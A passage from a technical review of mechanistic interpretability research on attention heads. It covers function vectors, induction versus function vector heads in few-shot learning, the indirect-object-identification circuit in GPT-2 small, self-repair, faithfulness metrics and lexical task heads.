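| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The choice of heads matters. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at one layer, accuracy without examples reached only 9.5%. The vector from the chosen heads also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed *When I think of the word "x", it usually means* with the opposite of x 0.3% of the time on its own and 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector added.

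Adding a function vector in late layers has little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. Researchers only partly understand its contents. Translating the vector into vocabulary words often reveals the kind of answer the task calls for, but those words alone are not enough to reproduce the vector's effect.

This result is much closer to control than most results about heads, since the researchers specified a behaviour and produced it on new inputs. The English-to-French vector sometimes made the model translate the whole sentence after the requested word, so the control isn't perfectly targeted. The result also shows only that the vector is sufficient to start the task. Ablation is needed to test whether an intact model needs these heads when it has good examples.

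### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They used 26 tasks to find function vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy after ablation. Each test prompt contained ten examples.

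They first took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head had a higher function vector score than 90–95% of all heads.

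Next they mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of heads. Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, as earlier studies had found.

Because of the correlation, some of the ablated induction heads could also have been function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation of induction heads but spared the top 2% of function vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy then fell about as much as it did after ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

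They give three reasons why earlier work had pointed to induction heads. The most important is that the result depends on the measure. When they scored the same ablations by token-loss difference, removing induction heads instead had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The second is the correlation between the two kinds of head, which meant that induction heads were credited with effects that came from both. The third is that much of the earlier detailed work used small models, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

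A training experiment shows why the two measures differ so much. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the training loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the passage. These made up 31.7% of all tokens, so a good part of predicting ordinary text is repetition. The altered model became much worse at repeating random sequences, and its token-loss difference deteriorated during training.

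The altered model could still learn from a few examples in the prompt. On 34 tasks whose answers the model has to generate, such as naming capitals or translating words, it scored 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that happened to have the same answer as the test question, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The normal model had gained some of its accuracy by copying answers from the examples. When the researchers computed the token-loss difference only at positions where copying could not help, the normal model's sudden jump disappeared.

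Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, also found that function vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads more for the token-loss difference, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Two of their models relied on induction heads more than a conventional model did, even for few-shot tasks: one started training with four layers and grew by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, and the other ran one block twice. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that existed before the first duplication.

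Yin and Steinhardt's comparison favours function vector heads in one respect, because the score used to select them measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The function vector heads left intact when induction heads were ablated also had fairly high induction scores, so they could have done some of the copying that the ablation was meant to eliminate.

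The kind of task matters too, and induction heads remain essential where the answer has to come from the prompt. Copying can supply the answer in Crosbie and Shutova's prompts, which contain both "Foo" and "Bar", but not in the capitals prompt, where "Cairo" never appears. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results on synthetic token sequences that a model can predict only from earlier parts of the same sequence. Ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

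### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head made the reverse change. A role assigned to a head may therefore hold only for one stage of training.

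Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that some heads lose once they have learned a better one. Alternatively, a function vector head may combine induction with something else, and its induction score falls as its attention serves more purposes. They lean towards the first explanation, because ablating function vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance badly. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores, which the stepping-stone account doesn't explain.

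In Şahin and colleagues' normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached induction scores above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one in their altered model. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in the altered model, six lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, so the attention-based scores overstated how much induction remained. Function vector heads still formed, and few-shot learning began at about the same time as in the normal model. Function vector heads can therefore form without many induction heads appearing early in training. A weaker version of the stepping-stone account could still be true, since training didn't remove copying entirely.

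### Training a model to have more induction heads

If induction heads cause few-shot learning, encouraging them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 into the training text. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models received snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of the two kinds. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

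Few-shot learning did not improve consistently. At 1 billion parameters, the best snippet-trained model averaged 24.3% on 14 standard benchmarks, and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2%. On 19 tasks from the collection of Todd and colleagues, the two kinds of model performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at the largest. The natural-text model also predicted ordinary text better at every size, with a perplexity of 14.1 against 14.9 at 1 billion parameters.

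Sabry and Belz say that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the smaller models, where induction heads formed in earlier layers and there were slightly more of them. At 1 billion parameters, the largest size, they counted 12 heads with a positive induction score in the natural-text model and 6 in the model trained on forward copying, so the effect of extra induction can't be judged at that size. The smaller models do show that more induction activity doesn't necessarily improve few-shot learning.

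The researchers then removed the strongest induction head in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Forward copying, induction heads removed | Forward copying, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
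| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text models more. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training concentrates the computation in a few heads, while training on copying spreads it over redundant ones. If one subtracts the effect of removing random heads, though, the damage at 0.5 billion parameters is greater for forward copying (14.1 points) than for natural text (10.4). A 17% gain from removing random heads also suggests a lot of noise. Since the ablation didn't exclude function vector heads, part of the damage may have come from heads that serve as both induction and function vector heads.

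### Heads that hide each other's effects

Redundancy among induction heads is well established in smaller models. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer models without MLPs to label images. Each prompt showed two images with random labels, then a third without a label. The model had to find which of the first two matched the third and copy its label. All eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour, and the full model was almost always right.

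When Singh and colleagues switched off the eight heads one at a time, accuracy barely changed, except that losing the strongest head lowered it to about 98%. Accuracy was also about 98% when they kept only the strongest head and switched off the other seven. Either the strongest head alone or the other seven together could therefore do nearly the whole task, so removing one head at a time can understate how much a head can do. Unlike backup heads, these heads were already contributing before any were removed.

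The earlier layer had redundant heads too. Three previous-token heads each fed several induction heads, so there was no one-to-one pairing. Singh and colleagues also trained models with only one active head in the second layer. All of them eventually learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads speed up learning even though the finished model hardly needs them.

Ablating heads in groups, as Yin and Steinhardt did, accounts for much of this redundancy, but it can hide heads that have opposite effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on prompts in which a hidden rule labels pairs of numbers A or B, for example A if they add up to more than 7. Wang selected heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples and tested separately whether each one supported or opposed the right answer.

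In Pythia-410M, on one set of rules, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability advantage of the right answer by 0.25 nats. Removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together barely changed it, which on its own would have suggested that these heads are irrelevant. Across three models and two sets of rules, removing the opposing heads improved accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

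These gains start from a low level, since the 410-million-parameter model scored only 54.6% on a two-way choice before the ablation. The heads' effect also depends on the task. One group pushed the model away from right answers on a rule task but towards them when the task was to give antonyms. Removing such heads permanently could therefore improve performance on one task and worsen it on another.

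### Predicting and preventing copying

A high induction score should mean that a model tends to continue repeated sequences. Bajaj and colleagues tested this in four model families with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. They averaged the results over 5,000 orders to cancel out associations between particular words.

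In five of the eight models, the most likely continuation was the word that had followed the repeated word earlier. Llama 3.1 8B barely favoured that word, and the base version of Mistral 7B favoured the repeated word itself. Average induction scores would not have predicted these differences. Base Mistral had the highest average, at 0.54, and both Llama versions scored above Qwen2.5 7B, which did favour the word that had followed.

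In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the probability of the following word fell from 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0002 with 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised this probability. Induction heads thus drive the behaviour in models that show it, but their average score is a poor predictor of which models do.

Preventing copying is also different from getting the right answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts for which copying an example and applying the definitions give different answers. A typical prompt defines word endings ("big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak"), then shows examples such as "big one zud = zud-or-um". Asked for "big many wug", a model that applies the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the ending of the nearest example answers "wug-or-um".

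Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three showed no clear preference. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. Disabling the heads that most favoured copying made the copied answer less likely but did not reverse the preference.

Yang and colleagues also tried to suppress copying during further training of SmolLM2-360M by penalising ten copy-favouring heads for attending to the misleading ending. Those heads' attention to the ending fell almost to zero, but the model still never produced the correct form when it had to write the answer itself. In other training runs, models did learn to produce the correct form from documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions that require them.

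## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to copy "Mary" from the prompt rather than "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, finds the answer. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "the canonical worked example of head-level circuit discovery". Other researchers have re-examined it many times, so its weaknesses are unusually well known.

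The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it averaged 3.56, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. Its average probability was 49%, because words other than the two names also received some probability.

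Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds all the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

### How the heads reach "Mary"

The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. Ordinary patching lets a head's changed output affect everything after it, while path patching passes the change only to chosen receivers, such as the final logits or the queries of certain heads, and holds the other heads at their original values. The replacement outputs came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name was the right answer.

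They found 26 heads in seven classes. Layers and heads count from 0, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Mostly attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the name occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Where the name occurred before |
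| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Mostly names, once the name movers are gone |

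The name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into a score for each word in the vocabulary. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

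The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) keep the name movers away from "John" by changing their queries. They pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate these, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some had different names in the same positions, and others had the two names swapped. The results roughly followed a simple sum:

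logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

In the formula, each signal is 1 in its original form and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it concerns an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured difference was −3.16. The model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Changing four heads produced a specific wrong answer, which comes close to control. But the experiment measured only the two names' logits, so it doesn't show what else changed.

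The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop that came from doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions caused less than 8% of that drop. Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token they attend to, which would be "went" here. But later heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", in a way that Wang and colleagues did not work out.

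The analysis also left the MLPs unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later MLPs at once made the model fail.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(K) is the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside a set K. The averages come from three-name sentences with the same template, so they preserve the information that a name comes next but not which name.

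- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so the circuit alone should do about as well as the model.
- Completeness requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit, so the same damage should affect both equally.
- Minimality requires that, for each head v, there is some K for which |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large, so no head is superfluous.

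The circuit did well on faithfulness, keeping 87% of the model's logit difference (a gap of 0.46). Completeness is harder to achieve. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each do the task alone, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because removing that mechanism stops the circuit from doing the task but not the model.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the subsets with the largest gaps found some of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore omits something the model can use, at least when other heads are missing. The subsets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation.

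Every head passed the minimality test, but some barely did, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference. The choice of which heads to include in the circuit is also somewhat arbitrary. An earlier abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number of heads as 28.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, so it would have been the better explanation on faithfulness alone. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, although the search for the worst subsets found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

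### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers", choosing ones that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, while the rest had varied attention patterns.

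McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied this self-repair in more detail in *Copy Suppression* (2023). The two negative name movers account for 39% of it. They lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers are gone than when the name movers are copying it.

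An example with invented numbers shows how this affects ablation. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 1, and the remaining heads add 1.5, for a total of 3.5. If nothing else changed, removing the name movers would leave 0.5. But if the negative heads stop subtracting and the remaining heads raise their contribution to 3.3, the total is 3.3, so the measured loss is 0.2 even though the name movers had been contributing 3.

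Kadem and Zheng point out that tests of faithfulness often assume that removing one component has the same effect whatever else is present. But with self-repair, a head's importance depends on which other heads remain. Path patching to the logits avoids part of this problem by holding later heads fixed and measuring only a head's direct contribution. However, researchers can't use it to predict how the model will behave once the head is actually removed.

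The trigger for the backup heads is still unclear. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of the right name, and most backup heads hardly responded, so the trigger must lie mainly in another part of the output. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups exist because the model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but did not test this.

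### One head on ordinary text

The label "negative name mover" describes head 10.7 only on sentences about people giving things to each other. McDougall and colleagues tried to explain what the head does on all ordinary text, and they call the behaviour they found copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

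The head's weights support this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. For 95.7%, when the model is predicting a token, the head's query matches that same token better than any other. The researchers then removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept its response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and from that response they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's logit. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

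share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression kept / change with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

On a large sample of web text, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect. The figure was 82% for the net effect on prediction loss, but only 45% for the absolute change in loss, which doesn't let gains and losses cancel. The attention filter or the output filter alone also gave more than 50% for many other heads, so a score well above zero is not strong evidence of copy suppression by itself. A stricter test, which recomputed the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone, recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% with related words included and adjustments fitted for each token.

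The general role still explains more than the narrow label. It implies that head 10.7 should oppose repetition in random sequences, and the head did so more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. On the same account, the head opposes "Mary", the correct name, because the name movers are predicting a word that has already appeared. But McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts. On individual tokens, the head made predictions worse almost as often as it improved them.

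### Predicting mistakes on new sentences

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after both names have appeared and before John gives anything away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% on the normal sentences. In control passages, where the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

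The prediction was right about the direction of the effect but not its size. Taken literally, the proposed procedure would discard both names and leave nothing to output, yet the model still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of the passages. Wang and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand the mechanism, and that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

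Even within the original templates, the circuit matches the model better on average than on individual sentences. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured how much of the model's logit difference the circuit reproduced on each sentence. The average was reasonable, but the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and there were extreme outliers. The circuit also did better when the name to be avoided came first ("When John and Mary …, John …") than when it came second.

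*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small in its run of the task, well below the original figure of 99.3%, so the model's mistakes deserve more attention. An explanation of how the model usually gets the right name doesn't by itself identify the sentences on which it fails.

### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues also showed that the same circuit can get many faithfulness scores besides 87%, depending on the method. Wang and colleagues had replaced the whole outputs of heads outside the circuit. Their diagram specifies which head feeds which, so replacing single connections between heads matches it better. Doing so gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when the replacement values came from a single other sentence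 instead of an average, and when values were replaced at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on the real data than averaging the percentages.

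Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include the heads that supply it. Mean ablation preserves that information and tests only the choice between names. They illustrate this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. Three automatic methods seemed to miss parts of the circuit when the reference assumed zero ablation, but all three recovered it perfectly when the reference used the same kind of ablation as the methods did.

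### How much discovered circuits vary

Automatic methods now search for circuits by scoring every connection and keeping the most important ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are. They used this task and two others, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and compared circuits by the overlap between their sets of connections:

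overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of the same data and repeated the circuit search on each. The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average, close to the overlap of two 10-connection circuits that share 7 connections (7/13, or 0.54). Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits from paraphrased prompts by 0.80, so the exact choice of examples mattered more than the wording. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that circuits should overlap by at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable.

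Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small was measured exactly on single prompts, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With the fast approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation was larger relative to the average and often exceeded it.

Changing the search settings could produce almost unrelated circuits. For the name task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven combinations of settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 connections, whose overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.07 to 1. But all seven were poor explanations, since their output differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. This is good evidence against trusting a single automatic search. It is weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' circuit, because they found it by hand and checked the role of most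 classes of heads separately.

Rediscovering this circuit has also become a doubtful test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because an agent could give a largely correct account of it without having found anything in the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads by reference to published work. It credits the discovery to the wrong organisation and describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the logit of "John", when they mainly affect the name movers' attention.

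### The same task in newer models

Wang and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium. They found that few heads affected the logits directly, and not all of those heads attended to the two names. The seven classes may therefore not carry over even to the next larger GPT-2 model.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on the task. Pythia gives every head its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. This design is now common because it saves memory. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until the logit difference had fallen by 80%.

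| Model | Normal logit difference | Removals needed | Layer of the most important head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 | 0 |

The contrast between the Pythia and Qwen models was larger on repeated random sequences, where the two bigger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 removals and the Qwen models needed 2 to 6. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates a circuit in one or two heads, and that large modern models may therefore be easier to study than researchers expect.

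But the two kinds of removal are not equivalent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 query heads share two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disables six heads. The five most important heads, 0.6 to 0.10, all belong to one of these groups of six. One removal in Qwen can therefore have as much effect as six in Pythia, which is more than any Pythia model needed on this task.

The critical head's location in the two larger Qwen models also raises doubts, because it is in the first layer, which language models generally can't do without. Removing all the attention heads in that layer also cut accuracy on factual prompts such as "The capital of France is" by 97% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93% in the largest. Damage to such different tasks suggests that the layer supplies something basic to both, rather than containing a circuit for choosing names. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random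 head from a middle layer, which did no harm, but this doesn't test whether the first layer is specific to the task.

The model families also differ in their training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. A fair comparison would require training models that differ only in whether their query heads share keys and values, removing the same number of query heads from each, and checking the effect on unrelated tasks.

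## Heads that name the task, and why rewording a prompt changes the answer

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy, even when the task stays the same. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that replacing one object phrase with another in GPT-2 small's name task moved accuracy by 85 percentage points. Newer models have the same problem. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of one set of words, varying the instructions and the number of worked examples. Accuracy differed by up to a factor of four.

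Their explanation is that equivalent prompts activate many of the same attention heads, which represent the task, but activate them to different degrees.

Part of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of the scores across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

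An average score can stay stable while individual answers change. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Single-word tasks may also have a scoring problem, because a model that replies "The opposite of push is pull" fails any test that checks only the first word.

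### Translating head outputs into words

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to translate each head's output at the last token into vocabulary words. For each task, they listed words that describe it, such as "city" and "capital" for naming capitals. A head counts as a lexical task head for one prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring words is on the list. It counts for a whole style of prompt (instructions or worked examples) if it meets that test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

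The clearest example is head 16.25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompt | Among the head's top words |
|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | companies, firms |
| The country where Band-e Amir National Park is located is | countries, nations |

The second prompt is the most informative because it contains no word for "city". In the other three, the head could just be copying a word from the instruction.

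The study covers 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and 17 simple tasks, including antonyms, plurals, translation and currencies. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and for examples, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

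The criterion is loose, and the choice of words is subjective. As a check, the researchers had three other language models write the lists and found comparable heads.

The same head may affect two prompts differently even if it is active in both, so the researchers tested the heads' effects with activation patching. As with function vectors, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then multiplied these averages by a scaling factor and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between about 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects.

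As a control, the researchers inserted the same heads' outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency. This did not have the same effect, so the result depends on what the heads output and not only on which heads the researchers changed. The wide range also means that, for some tasks, most of the computation must happen outside these heads.

The heads also gave some control over longer outputs. When the researchers amplified the "Python" heads by a moderate factor, the model switched from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. With a small factor it continued in JavaScript, and with a large one it repeated the word "Python". The switch was not always useful. In the paper's example, the model wrote its Python as comments inside a JavaScript function, where it would not run.

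### From the task to the answer

Lexical task heads name the task but don't supply the answer. Yang and colleagues found other heads whose top words include the answer, such as "Tokyo". These are fact-recall heads, which the paper calls retrieval heads. Amplifying the lexical task heads made more of the fact-recall heads produce the right answer, and made each one raise the answer's logit more. The researchers suggest that the task signal filters the subject's associations. For example, "Japan" is associated with Tokyo, kimonos and the Japanese language, and the signal "cities" would favour Tokyo.

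Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found a similar division of labour in classification from examples. Suppose the examples label film reviews "positive" or "negative". The model has to recognise that the answer is one of these two words, and then choose between them. The paper scores each head on both parts:

recognition score = length of the part of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label words' unembedding vectors

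learning score = average logit advantage the head gives the right label over the wrong ones / recognition score

A head that raises both labels equally can score high on recognition but scores zero on learning. Recognition heads and learning heads overlapped little. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning. This suggests that in classification, induction heads mostly promote the set of possible labels and do less to pick the right one.

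### Weak signals and competing tasks

Yang and colleagues propose that a prompt can fail because it activates the lexical task heads too weakly to overcome the model's other tendencies. For example, when a prompt asks which company makes the Bluesmobile, a Dodge car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gives the film's name instead of Dodge.

Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads than failed prompts did, and the heads' output vectors were longer on average. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy as the prompt gained worked examples. But any component that responds to examples would probably show the same trend, so this correlation is weak evidence for these heads in particular.

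The researchers also tried to repair failed prompts by replacing the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. The model then answered some of the failed prompts correctly. So a stronger task signal can correct an error, but this doesn't show that a weak signal caused it. A strong enough signal may override an error that has some other cause, much as ROME could insert a new fact at almost any layer. The test also used only failed prompts, so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Amplifying the heads on prompts the model already answers correctly would show how many new errors the method causes.

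Other failures involve a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answers "America" instead of naming the producer. Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so that example fits both "name the producer" and "name the country". Prompts with ambiguous examples like this activated the producer heads less, and the country heads more, than prompts whose examples fit only the producer task.

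In a second test, the model had to pick the even number from a pair. After the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, it did so 94% of the time on new pairs. After [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, where the even number comes first in both pairs, its accuracy was 0%. Picking the first number fits those examples equally well, so that score overstates the model's failure. The evidence from the heads is also less clear here, because the "even number" heads in the paper's examples produce words such as "pair" and "two", which describe the list whatever the rule is.

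These prompts are ambiguous, unlike clear rewordings of a single task. A careful reader could spot the ambiguity without looking inside the model.

### Different function vector heads for instructions and examples

An earlier study seems to contradict the idea of a shared representation. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended function vectors from examples to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* To score heads for instructions, they replaced the original method's shuffled examples with irrelevant text, such as a Wikipedia passage of about the same length and probability as the instruction. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

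They then compared the 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions with the 20 for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the top heads differ.

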